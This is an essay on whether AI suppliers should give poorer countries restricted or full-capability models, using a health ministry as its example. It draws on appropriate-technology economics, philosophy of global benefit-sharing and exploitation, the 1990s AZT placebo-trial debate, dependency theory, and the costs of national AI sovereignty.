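Later economists asked why good, cheap methods are scarce. In 1969 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proposed that technical progress is localized, meaning that it improves the method in use but does little for other ways of making the same thing. Engineers who spend a decade refining an automated loom learn almost nothing that would help a handweaver. Verhoogen (2022) concludes that poorer countries therefore find that the best techniques come from rich countries and work best under the conditions there.

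Susanto Basu and David Weil built this idea into a growth model in 1998. In their model, each technique is specific to a certain amount of capital per worker, so a country with little capital can't use improvements made at a higher level until it has saved enough to reach that level, even if the foreign knowledge is free.

Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti argued in 2001 that skills can cause a similar mismatch. Firms design technology for the workforces of rich countries, where skilled workers are plentiful. A new machine might triple a technician's output but add only 10 percent to an untrained worker's. If both produced the same amount before, the machine more than doubles average output in a country where 60 percent of workers are technicians. Where only 10 percent are technicians, it raises average output by 29 percent, so the gap between the two countries grows even though both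 have the machine.

For a long time this argument was mostly theoretical. As Jacob Moscona explains in *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, it is hard to measure where a technology is appropriate. It can be measured in agriculture, because pests and plant diseases differ from place to place and breeders have to choose which ones to work on. An American seed company has good reason to protect maize from the western corn rootworm, which American farmers face, but little reason to study the African maize stalk borer.

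Moscona and Sastry, in *Inappropriate Technology*, used data on crop pests, plant varieties and patents to test the idea across the world. Inventors concentrate on local threats, with an average of 1.7 patents for each pest or disease that occurs in their own country and 0.1 for each one that does not. Countries whose pests differ from those of the leading innovators receive less new technology and produce less. Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

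This is a large effect for a single cause, but other causes account for most of the gap, and the figure depends on an economic model as well as the data. AI tools can be mismatched in the same way. The Nigerian diagnostic tool, for example, ordered too many laboratory tests. Acemoglu (2022) expects technology in general to become less suitable for poorer countries, partly because companies can now aim their research more precisely and partly because AI adds to an existing trend toward replacing labour.

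None of this work gives a reason to restrict technology. A Kenyan farmer gains little from maize bred to resist an American pest, but taking that maize off the market would not help her either. She needs maize bred to resist the stalk borer. In the ministry's case, the research supports paying for adaptation to local languages, clinical rules and health records, but it does not address whether the supplier should also remove the coding and agent abilities.

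### Fit as a principle

*Technology Choice* (Willoughby, 1990) separates the principle of appropriate technology from the movement that campaigned for it and from the pumps, stoves and other devices the movement promoted. The principle is that people should tailor a technology to a particular place and time, taking into account physical conditions such as climate and resources as well as the users' institutions, politics and aims. It does not require the technology to be small, although people often take small size to be the point of Schumacher's argument because his best-known title praises smallness.

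On this definition, whether a device is appropriate depends partly on where it is used. Willoughby cites work in India on biogas digesters, which turn dung into cooking gas. Where a few families owned most of the land, small digesters widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants. Larger ones owned jointly by groups of peasants would have helped the poor most, so requiring appropriate technology to be small would have ruled out the better option.

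Willoughby compares fitting technology to local conditions with tailoring a suit. The tailor has to measure the customer and ask what the suit is for, then measure again later because people change. Similarly, an AI model that suits a clinic with no internet connection may stop suiting it once the clinic gets connected. The supplier also can't judge the fit alone, because the model has to serve the ministry's own goals.

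A technology can also meet its designer's standards without meeting its user's needs. A model might answer every clinical question accurately but fail to reduce needless referrals to the district hospital, which is what the ministry wanted it to do. Willoughby warns that the problems caused by a bad fit often appear only after the money has been spent, when the system is hard to change.

### Small and frugal AI

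The World Bank's "small AI" is the closest current equivalent to the £100 technology. It means affordable tools that do a specific job, run on everyday devices such as phones and work with limited data, computing power and connectivity. "Frugal AI" is a looser term for getting an acceptable result with less data, hardware and energy. Its supporters include people who worry about AI's environmental impact in rich countries.

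Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, so that it picks up much of the large model's skill at a narrow task. They can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 4 billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on many ordinary phones. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at the same precision, takes up about 200 gigabytes and needs a server with expensive chips.

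Such a model has advantages for the rural clinic because it keeps working when the connection fails and patients' records can stay on the device. A health worker can also take it to a village without power and use it until the battery runs out. It will know less than the large model and will probably reason less well about unusual cases, though only field trials can show how much this matters to patients.

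These tools may also have more money behind them than Schumacher's did. Schumacher helped found the Intermediate Technology Development Group, now called Practical Action, in the mid-1960s, and Kaplinsky describes the spread of appropriate technology in that period as largely charity. Kaplinsky expected this to change as incomes rose and China and India became the main sources of innovation for poor customers. Chinese open-weight models and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI partly fit that forecast, although price and language have driven much of their work and they serve many customers who are not poor.

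### Where capital is still scarce

Schumacher's strongest argument, that capital was scarce, applies less well to models than to factories. A country that spent £1,000 on one modern workplace could not spend the same money on ten cheaper ones. But once a company has trained a model, it can give the ministry a copy for almost nothing, without taking one away from anybody else. The shortage of capital that made method B attractive is therefore not a reason to supply a weaker copy.

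Running the model does use scarce resources, because every answer takes computing time and electricity. Suppose a nurse asks 50 questions a day, 250 days a year, and each question and answer together take 2,000 tokens. This comes to 25 million tokens a year. At $0.07 per million, the price the World Bank reported for a model about as good as the first ChatGPT, the annual cost is $1.75. If a much stronger model cost $10 per million, the annual cost would be $250. For 5,000 nurses, the ministry would pay $8,750 a year for the first model and $1.25 million for the second.

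A health service could employ many people with that difference, so a smaller model may well be the right choice for routine questions. But this is a reason for the ministry to buy the smaller model, and it can still buy the larger one for difficult cases. The argument for the smaller model also weakens as prices fall. If the larger model's price dropped to $0.50 per million tokens, all 5,000 nurses could use it for $62,500 a year.

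Poor connectivity and basic devices can also make a smaller model necessary. A hosted model is useless in a clinic with no signal, whatever it costs, and a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory can't hold a 200-gigabyte model. These limits seldom apply to a whole country, though, and the programmers at the ministry's headquarters probably have a decent connection. The clinic could use both, with a small model on the phone for daily work and a large hosted one that the nurse consults when the phone is back in range.

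Schumacher's factory owner had to choose between two sets of machines, but the ministry can combine two models if the supplier will sell both. Schumacher's arithmetic therefore doesn't justify a supplier's refusal to provide the stronger one. The supplier needs another reason, such as the security concerns about biology and cyberattacks.

### When the stronger model fits better

Schumacher wanted poor countries to have technology that used their abundant labour and needed little capital, which they lacked. A country can also be short of skills, and the health ministry is short of programmers. An agent that does several days' work on the patient-records system saves skilled labour, which the country has very little of. By Schumacher's reasoning, the ministry's programmers have a better claim to the strongest coding model than a company with a thousand engineers does.

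A strong model may also be easier to use. It is more likely to cope with a vague question, a mixture of two languages or badly organized records, whereas a weak one may need a careful user who notices its mistakes. Advanced factory machinery usually required better-trained operators and purer materials than simpler versions did, but an AI model that is simpler to build can be harder to use.

Schumacher's concern for jobs complicates this argument. He borrowed from the art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy a distinction between a tool, such as a carpet loom, which extends a worker's skill, and a machine, such as a power loom, which takes over the essentially human part of the work. By that test he might have welcomed a model that helps a nurse diagnose patients and opposed an agent that replaces hundreds of clerks, especially in a town with few other jobs. Acemoglu has a similar worry about technology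 that replaces labour.

A model's capability is a poor guide to whether it will replace workers or help them. A fairly weak model can replace clerks who copy forms, while a very strong one can help a nurse who keeps her job. A ministry that wants to protect employment will do better to choose which tasks to automate than to accept a less capable model for every task.

### Repair and local manufacture

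Schumacher cared at least as much about whether local people could understand, repair and reproduce a technology as about its price. A villager could see how a simple loom worked, and a local carpenter could mend it, alter it for a different yarn and build another. He thought the best aid was useful knowledge, because a community that receives only equipment still depends on the donor for replacements.

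A closed, restricted model meets none of these conditions. If it mistranslates the word for a symptom, the programmers may have to report the error and wait for a company with many larger customers to fix it. In this respect the model is closer to the African textile mill, with its imported machines and maintenance staff, than to the £100 technology, though it may look modest beside a frontier system.

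An open-weight model comes much closer. The ministry's programmers can fix it themselves and copy it for every clinic, which is easier than building a second loom, although they still could not build the model that replaces it.

Besides shrinking the model, a supplier that wanted to follow Schumacher would therefore have to publish the weights, permit changes, share the methods it used to adapt the model to local languages, and train people at the ministry to do the next adaptation themselves. It could still recommend a small model for the clinics, but Schumacher's argument would give it no reason to stop the ministry from choosing a larger one.

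## The argument that everyone should get the best version

Schumacher would have let the health ministry choose a larger model if it wanted one. Some philosophers go further and think that people in poorer countries have a right to share in the benefits of the best technology. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this view. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to act on it.

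The argument starts with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save both mother and child in a difficult birth. To protect their business they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, and most doctors had nothing like it until a Flemish surgeon published his own design in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

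Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, by which they mean technology that transforms many parts of life and could do enormous good. They offer five arguments and are fairly open about the limits of each.

### Five arguments for sharing

The first argument is that people have human rights to basic goods such as health care and education, and a technology is sometimes the only way, or the best practical way, to provide them, as with a drug that stops an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI is not yet necessary for most rights, and that the duty falls first on a country's own government, although it can pass to whoever is able to help when that government fails. They describe the claim as "capped" because it ends once people's basic needs are met.

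Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Strict consequentialists think that everyone must always bring about the best outcome they can, which many philosophers reject as too demanding. The argument needs only a weaker principle, that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Critics can reply that frontier models are very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would weigh that cost against the size of the benefit, but they concede that some philosophers care about the absolute cost. In the ministry's case, the company has already built the model, and another copy costs it almost nothing. Still, a company that expected to give everything away might never have built the model, so the principle has to allow for developers to earn a decent return.

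The third argument starts from luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. If that is unfair, people with better luck have some responsibility to reduce the unfairness. One reason to share technology rather than just money is that rich countries are not sending enough money. Another is that technology has shaped countries' prospects more than most things. Some sceptics agree that the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that this gives anyone a duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply only that most people treat fairness as a reason to act.

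Developers also owe something for the knowledge they use. They draw on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the work of living people, including teachers, miners and the taxpayers who fund research. Developers collect this public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, so the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people who passively receive a public good need not pay for it hardly applies to them. Whether everyone has contributed is less clear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention young children and the inhabitants of remote islands as hard cases, but reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so sharing with everyone is the best practical approximation. This argument is awkward for speakers of the ministry's two neglected languages, whose problem is that developers have used so little of their text.

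The last argument concerns the rules of the world economy. They are coercive, people can't opt out of them, and they shape nearly everyone's life, so many philosophers think they have to meet standards of justice much as a state's laws do. Trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while exposing those in poorer ones. Philosophers disagree about how demanding global justice is, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present economy fails even the weaker standards. Rich states have the main duty to correct this, but technology companies share some of it because they profit from the system and have the power to help.

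Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that none of the five arguments is decisive. They think that together the arguments create a strong reason to share, though other considerations could still outweigh it. They accept that inventors may receive more than other people, but reject an inventor's claim to keep all the benefit.

### Why a right to benefit is not a right to the same model

A company could meet this standard by giving its technology away, selling it cheaply, or paying part of its profits into a global fund. Providing a restricted model or funding more nurses might also qualify. A model that the clinic can't use because the clinic has no signal would not qualify, since people have to actually receive the benefit.

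Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish the right to benefit from any right to a say in how a technology is governed. They think the second right probably exists but do not argue for it. The ministry therefore can't use their conclusion to demand the company's best model, or the power to write the rules for the model it gets.

The conclusion that "everyone should get the best version" also requires a premise about cost, namely that the full model would provide more benefit for almost no extra money. If that is true, and the company owes the ministry a substantial benefit, the company needs a reason to supply less. The premise is plausible for software, though it would not be for hospitals or power stations.

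### Can a welcome gift be wrong?

The company can reply that it did not have to offer the ministry anything, and that the ministry is glad to have the model. It can also ask how doing some good could be wrong if doing none would have been permissible.

Philosophers know this reply as the non-worseness claim, a name that comes from Alan Wertheimer's work on exploitation in the 1990s. Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, as Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if four conditions hold:

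- you have a right not to deal with them at all;
- both sides gain;
- both sides consent;
- nobody else suffers.

Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, explain its appeal. If neither side has to benefit the other, it seems odd to call it immoral when they choose to.

The ministry's case may not satisfy all four conditions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would question the first, since a company with a duty to share may not be entitled to withhold its model. The minister can consent to the contract, but the patients and programmers have not consented to it. A free foreign model might also ruin a local firm that was about to sell the ministry its own model.

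Even if all the conditions hold, the claim can count against the company's rivals instead of defending the company. Suppose we are sure that the restricted offer is wrong. If offering nothing is no better, the companies that ignore poorer countries are also doing wrong, and perhaps we have been too easy on them.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim. Their standard example is a trader who finds a hiker dying of thirst in the desert and charges $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than if the trader had never come along, but worse off than at a fair price. It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. The test can't be an equal split of the gains, because a hiker who values survival at $1 million already gets 99.9 percent of them.

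Exploitation also requires the stronger side to gain something. A company that gives the ministry a restricted model and takes nothing in return may be stingy, but it is not exploiting anybody. If it takes patient records, or the ministry's promise to buy nothing from its competitors, the charge of exploitation becomes much more serious.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation occurs when an earlier injustice gives one side better terms, and the other worse terms, than they would otherwise have had. The ministry might be poor partly because of colonial rule or unfair trade, and the company could profit from that without having caused it. Matt Zwolinski's counterexample is a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime but exploits nobody. That defence fits the company less well, because the builder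 gave the victim the usual terms, while the company withholds from the ministry what it sells elsewhere.

A different complaint is about status. Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploiters dominate people by using power over them to enrich themselves. Richard Arneson objects that anyone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer has a little of this power, and does nothing wrong if the price is fair. But people can mind being treated as inferiors even when nobody profits. Adam Smith observed that in eighteenth-century Britain a person needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame. The ministry's programmers might feel similar shame about working with a model that their foreign counterparts have outgrown.

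The reply that best fits software is that some duties begin only once we decide to help. Suppose a flood has cut off a house with two sick people in it, and a pharmacist would have to risk her life to reach them. Nobody could demand that she go. But if she goes and takes medicine for only one of them when she could easily take it for both, she does something wrong, even though one patient is better off than if she had stayed at home and neither is worse off.

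The company is in a similar position if it has paid to adapt its best model to local languages and then pays a little more to remove the coding abilities. It might answer that supplying the full model would also cost it money, because customers in richer countries could start buying through the ministry's account. That is a real cost, but checks on the account would probably reduce it more cheaply than supplying a weaker model would.

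None of this means the ministry should refuse. Faraci defends the common-sense view that a deal can be wrong even though outsiders should not stop it. Ferguson (2016), in *The paradox of exploitation*, also puts the weaker side's welfare ahead of the fairness of the terms. On either view, the ministry can sign the contract and still complain about it, and a foreign campaign group that got the deal cancelled would not have helped the patients.

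### The placebo trials of the 1990s

Doctors argued over the same question thirty years ago. In 1994 an American trial found that giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, and then to their newborns, cut transmission by about two-thirds. The full course cost about $800. According to The New York Review of Books, the countries that most needed it spent less than $25 a year per citizen on health care.

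Researchers hoped a much shorter course would do nearly as well. By 1997 sixteen projects were studying the question with about 17,000 women in developing countries. In fifteen of them, the control groups did not receive AZT. Most of the researchers gave these women a placebo, although they knew the full course worked.

The choice of comparison greatly affected the size of the trials. Suppose that 24 percent of untreated mothers pass on the virus, compared with 12 percent on the short course and 8 percent on the full one. A trial comparing the short course with a placebo has to detect a gap of 12 percentage points. If the comparison is with the full course, the gap is only 4 points, and the trial needs between five and six times as many women to detect it with the same confidence. But in a control group of 1,000 women, 240 babies would be infected if the mothers took the placebo and 80 if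 they took the full course.

In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, a 1997 editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Angell compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, entitled control groups to the "best proven" treatment. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the campaign group Public Citizen, thought researchers owed their subjects the sponsoring country's standard of care where possible. They made an exception for measures such as building an intensive care unit, but AZT's manufacturer could supply the drug free and sometimes did. Lurie also thought the trials made the wrong comparison. In The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, he says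 that researchers unsure whether the short course is as good as the long one should compare the two.

The heads of the two American agencies that funded many of the trials replied that the full course needed medical monitoring poor countries couldn't provide and might be unsafe for anaemic and undernourished women. They added that placebo trials would give an answer sooner. The AIDS researcher David Ho pointed out that "giving nothing is the current standard of care in Africa". The chairman of a Ugandan research committee wrote that these were Ugandan studies, done by Ugandans for the good of their own people.

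The defenders also argued, mostly in private, that health officials would find it hard to ask for money for a treatment that a trial had just shown to be second-class, but easy if the trial showed it to be far better than nothing. A supplier of restricted AI has the same incentive to test its model against clinics with no AI.

In February 1998 the first results showed that a $50 course cut transmission by 40 to 50 percent. This was good news for countries such as Thailand, which could afford it. But the critics objected to withholding the better treatment from women already in the researchers' care, and nobody had denied that a cheap one would be useful, so the results did not settle the argument.

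In October 2000 the World Medical Association, which maintains the Declaration of Helsinki, revised it to allow placebos only where no proven treatment existed. A year later it relaxed the rule in a notice, *WMA Clarifies Its Ethical Guidance On The Use Of Placebo-Controlled Trials*, which accepts a placebo for "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons" even when a proven treatment is available. Public Citizen, which was not a neutral party by then, blamed pressure from drug companies and American agencies. The 2008 revision kept the exception but changed an "or" to an "and", so that the placebo also had to cause no serious or irreversible harm. The AZT placebo groups would be difficult to defend under that wording.

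The later rules support the critics' position, but they cover people in experiments, who take risks for the sake of others. The ministry's patients would be in that position only if the company ran a trial on them. If it did, there would be a strong case for giving the comparison group the full model, at least for medical questions, unless the company had a safety reason to withhold it.

### Emmanuel and "underdeveloped" technology

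The economist Arghiri Emmanuel objected more harshly to second-best technology. The title of his *Technologie appropriée ou technologie sous-développée ?* (1981) suggests that technology made to suit an underdeveloped country might itself be underdeveloped. On this view, the technology fits the country's poverty so well that it helps preserve that poverty.

Fotopoulos's *Εξαρτημένη τεχνολογία και η διαδικασία της άνισης ανταλλαγής* ("Dependent technology and the process of unequal exchange") sets out Emmanuel's argument that poor countries should let in multinational companies. Emmanuel believed that low wages held poor countries back by making them sell their exports too cheaply. To catch up, Emmanuel argued, they needed the highest output per worker, which required the expensive, labour-saving machines of the rich countries, and multinationals owned those machines. As evidence, Emmanuel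 noted that incomes per person in the Third World grew by about 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1975, more than twice as fast as the rich countries had grown in the nineteenth century.

Fotopoulos replies that the gap had not closed. Income per person in the poorer countries was about 9 percent of the rich countries' level in 1950 and less than 8 percent in 1980, despite three decades of imported technology. He also objects that growth is not the same as development, because average income can rise while most people's lives stay the same. The second objection is better, because we can't judge from the income gap alone whether imported technology failed. Poor countries might have grown even more slowly without it.

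Economists who study the mismatch between technology and local conditions reply instead that technology from countries rich in skills and capital is perhaps "at best a mixed blessing" for other countries (*Reviving appropriate technology*, Jordan Times, 2022). The African textile mill Schumacher described, which had to import even its fibre, is an example.

Emmanuel's objection is more convincing for AI than it was for factories, because AI is cheap to copy. But Emmanuel expected multinationals to bring their best techniques abroad. The company in our example is keeping its AI's best abilities at home, so the ministry has no way to get them, even though it has Emmanuel's reason to want them.

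### Having enough, or having as much as others

Many of these disagreements depend on what people are entitled to. On a sufficiency view, justice requires that everyone have enough, and inequality above that line is not an injustice. On an equality view it also matters how people fare compared with others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's offer affects the share of patients who get the right treatment, and that hospitals in richer countries use the full model whatever happens:

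| What the ministry receives | Its clinics | Hospitals in richer countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| The restricted model | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| The full model | 76% | 95% | 19 points |

If decent care means treating 65 percent of patients correctly, people who hold the sufficiency view have no complaint about the restricted model. Those who hold the equality view still object that the clinics lose six points for no good reason, though both groups prefer the restricted model to nothing. An egalitarian who cared only about the gap would be just as happy to close it by making the richer hospitals worse, so most egalitarians also care about how well patients do.

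The sufficiency view is more demanding for the company than it looks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that what counts as a decent life depends partly on the technology of the time. If better AI raises expectations of basic care from 65 to 75 percent, an offer that was enough when the ministry signed will no longer be enough, even though the model works as well as before. A contract that satisfies this view would need to include regular upgrades to the model.

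Indirect losses also count on this view. The programmers have no basic right to a coding agent, but patients need their records, and a clinic that loses them may give someone the wrong drug. If a coding agent would have prevented that, the restriction can push care below the line even though the nurse still gets the same answers.

### What about dangerous abilities?

A right to benefit from AI does not include a right to knowledge that could help someone cause an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing knowledge that people could use for serious harm, provided the developer delivers the benefit another way. They would also restrict AI that helps authoritarian governments watch their citizens, so a developer may have reason to be cautious about supplying a ministry of such a government.

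In the flood example, the pharmacist may leave the second packet behind if it might explode and kill the neighbours. The non-worseness claim has a similar exception, since it covers only deals that harm nobody else. Supporters of equal access can therefore accept the security case for withholding some abilities, though that case is stronger for filtering dangerous requests than for supplying a smaller model, which would also remove harmless clinical reasoning. They ask the company to apply the same test in every country, as it would under Toh and Jain's tiers.

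The company would also have to make up for what it withholds. If it won't give the national tuberculosis laboratory its strongest biology functions, it could have its own staff analyze drug resistance and send back the results. The laboratory would have to ask a foreign company for each answer, which its staff might accept for a few sensitive questions but not for their daily work.

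## The argument for national and regional control

Even if the company gave the tuberculosis laboratory every biology function it asked for, the laboratory would still depend on the company to keep providing them. Supporters of national or regional control think this dependence is the real wrong, and that a better model doesn't fix it. It may even make things worse, because a ministry that builds its clinics around the best model in the world has more to lose when the terms change.

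Supporters of national and regional control would therefore ask the ministry who can switch the model off, who can see the patient records that pass through it, and whether its own staff will understand AI better in five years than they do today. Economists have argued for half a century about whether imported technology helps the people who use it learn or keeps them from learning.

### From dependency theory to AI

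Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that Latin America was falling behind because it sold raw materials and bought manufactured goods, and the prices of raw materials tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. In the 1960s and 1970s, dependency theorists such as the Brazilian economist Theotônio dos Santos went further, arguing that poor economies grew or stalled according to what rich countries wanted from them.

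Stewart (1977), in *Technological Dependence*, notes that these theorists saw dependence in culture and politics as well as in trade. Dependence also had supporters inside poor countries, where powerful groups came to represent the interests of rich countries. National control therefore does not necessarily mean control by the people who use a technology. For example, a minister whose relatives own the foreign supplier's local partner may willingly sign a bad contract.

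UNCTAD's *Technological Dependence* (1976), which the UN's trade and development body prepared for a conference in Nairobi, is the fullest official statement of the problem. It points out that Britain's reliance on France for wine and France's reliance on Britain for whisky caused no concern because the dependence was mutual, while poor countries' reliance on foreign technology was one-sided. Poor countries had granted only 6 percent of the world's 3.5 million patents, and their own nationals held less than a sixth of those. The typical African country with data had about 6 scientists and engineers per 10,000 people, compared with 112 in the rich market economies.

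More recent writers have applied these ideas to AI, often in the language of colonialism. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in 2020 that Western AI holds back local products in Africa and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the harvesting of personal data with the colonial seizure of land. Government ministers at an investment congress also called for joint action to avoid the "colonisation" of advanced technology, according to Khan (2026) in *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations*.

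"Colonisation" covers several complaints, some of which would still be valid even if imported AI taught local engineers a great deal. For example, taking people's data without fair payment is wrong whatever anyone learns from it. The claim about what local engineers learn is narrower, and there is evidence to test it.

### How imports could crowd out learning

Proponents claim that buying foreign technology takes away work from which local engineers would have learned, and that their inexperience then makes the foreign technology more expensive to replace. UNCTAD explained that a firm adopting a local technology bears the risk, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as the engineers who gain experience and their next employers. The firm therefore chooses the proven foreign product. Educating more engineers doesn't solve the problem if nobody at home hires them, because many will emigrate.

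Suppose a foreign company would maintain the ministry's clinical model for $1 million a year. A local firm would charge $1.5 million at first, but its price would fall by 10 percent with each year of experience.

| Year | Foreign company | Local firm, if it has had the contract since year 1 | Local firm, if it has never had the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 million | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |
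| 5 | $1.00 million | $0.98 million | $1.50 million |
| 10 | $1.00 million | $0.58 million | $1.50 million |

Hiring the local firm costs the ministry an extra $1.16 million over the first four years, which it recovers in year ten if we ignore interest. If the ministry hires the foreign company instead, replacing it in year ten will cost about $920,000 a year more than it might have. The figure could be higher, because by then the local firm's best engineers may have left and the ministry's records and routines will fit the foreign product.

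This is the old infant-industry argument, that a government should protect or subsidize a young industry until it has learned enough to compete. Economists usually add that the industry must eventually survive without help, and that the later savings must repay the cost of helping it. UNCTAD accepted temporary protection, but complained that many governments had kept it for firms too small to become efficient. Some had protected the local subsidiaries of multinationals, which had nothing to learn and made larger profits as a result.

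The argument is harder to make for AI because the foreign price doesn't stay at $1 million. If it also fell by 10 percent a year, the local firm would never catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a fall of about 65 percent a year. A local firm can use many of the same algorithms, so its costs would fall too, but experience would account for much less of the difference. The infant-industry case is therefore better for adapting and maintaining models, where knowledge of the clinics matters a lot, than for training large ones from scratch.

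### How East Asia learned from imports

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan imported much advanced technology and still learned to make their own. According to *Technology Transfer for Development* (Stewart, 1992), Japan and South Korea would import a technology, learn to reproduce it, and restrict further imports once a local alternative existed. India restricted imports much more broadly. It developed deep skills and even exported some technology, but many of its industries fell behind the rest of the world, and it paid far more for what it learned.

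Imports therefore don't always displace learning, but they may do so on some terms, and ownership seems to matter. South Korea relied heavily on licences, which let a local firm use a foreign technology for a fee. Foreign investment and joint ventures made up only 27 percent of the technology imports it approved between 1962 and 1981. The economist John Enos surveyed six Asian countries and repeatedly found more local technical effort where foreigners did not own the firm. But Singapore did well by welcoming multinationals, and Kenyan textile mills with foreign managers were more productive than mills in the Philippines.

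Governments could also get technology on better terms. In the 1970s several began to vet technology contracts, and Stewart reports that fees and restrictive clauses fell, while the number of contracts fell only in Argentina. The countries of the Andean Pact, a South American trade bloc, tried bargaining as a group and agreed common rules on foreign investment and technology in 1970. Chile left in 1976 after a dispute over those rules, which suggests that neighbouring countries may not keep to a common position when one of them can attract investment by offering easier terms.

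Good contract terms were probably not the main reason for South Korea's success. In a 1977 survey, 80 percent of its technology contracts contained confidentiality clauses, and a third required the buyer to stop using the technology when the contract ended. Both shares were higher than in Malaysia, Sri Lanka or Thailand. South Korean firms learned anyway, perhaps because so many people in the country were able to learn. By the late 1970s, it had a far higher proportion of scientists and engineers than Argentina, Brazil, India or Mexico. Stewart warns, however, that it is hard to tell which conditions caused a country's success and which were coincidental.

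The ministry could not simply copy this approach with a hosted model, because its programmers can't look inside a model on someone else's servers the way a Korean engineer could study a licensed machine on the factory floor. Stewart borrows a ladder of skills from the economist Sanjaya Lall. Its steps are operating a plant that foreigners built, expanding it without their help, adapting it, and designing the next one. Staff can use a hosted model for years without getting past the first step. With an open-weight model, they can reach the second by running more copies themselves and the third by retraining it on local records.

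Restriction can slow a country's technical progress. If the company withholds its coding agent, the programmers lose the tool that would most help three people do the work of ten. But a foreign refusal also works like an import ban the country didn't choose, and India's experience suggests that import bans can build local skills, though with serious drawbacks. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many skilled people a country already has. India had plenty of engineers to put to work, but a ministry with three programmers may have to do without the tool.

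### Which kinds of control a country can afford

In August 2026, two months after the US government's directive had cut off two of Anthropic's models, Woodward and Rogoyski asked which parts of AI a country could realistically control. They ruled out frontier training for any country starting with little or no capability. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and the cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Their estimates are rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion for a poor country. A determined government could afford, though, to train a model roughly a year behind the frontier.

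Several other kinds of control are much cheaper:

| What the country controls | Approximate cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Running models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier or government ending access |
| Data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| National models, retrained from open weights | Less than $10 million each | Companies neglecting local languages and needs |
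| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the models on offer |

These sums are small for Britain, the country that Woodward and Rogoyski examine most closely, but not for the ministry's country. If it has 20 million people, a $100 million computing centre costs $5 per person, while a $5 million retrained model costs 25 cents. Ten such countries could share the centre for 50 cents per person, but nine would depend on the one that hosts it.

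Owning the building doesn't remove foreign control either. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) similarly concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

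Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several layers of protection. A government would use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and keep a copy of an open-weight model on domestic machines. Staff would regularly practise switching to this copy, so that losing the foreign model would make services worse but not stop them. Diplomats would seek guarantees of access, including published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and a right to buy a substitute. Neighbouring countries would pool their computing capacity. Governments would also train specialists and give them reasons to stay, and would keep paying for basic computer security.

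The guarantees are the hardest part for the ministry to get. Even close allies don't fully trust such promises. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe therefore built its own system, Galileo, while Russia and China developed theirs. Poorer countries gained from this without paying for it, since an ordinary phone can now use several of these systems at once. Rival AI suppliers could protect the ministry in the same way, if its records and software don't tie it to one of them.

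*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) advises governments to find a point in the AI supply chain where others depend on them. This suits a country that makes chips or the machines that produce them. A poorer country may have minerals, but they give it little bargaining power unless it can also process them. The paper also stresses the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. An open-weight fallback can keep the clinics running, but the larger this gap is, the more their standard of service drops.

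The fallback can require a lot of hardware. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, though a clinic network could manage with a far smaller model. Open models may also become harder to get, since the US government has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese ones. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on being able to download them later.

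### Two models and their costs

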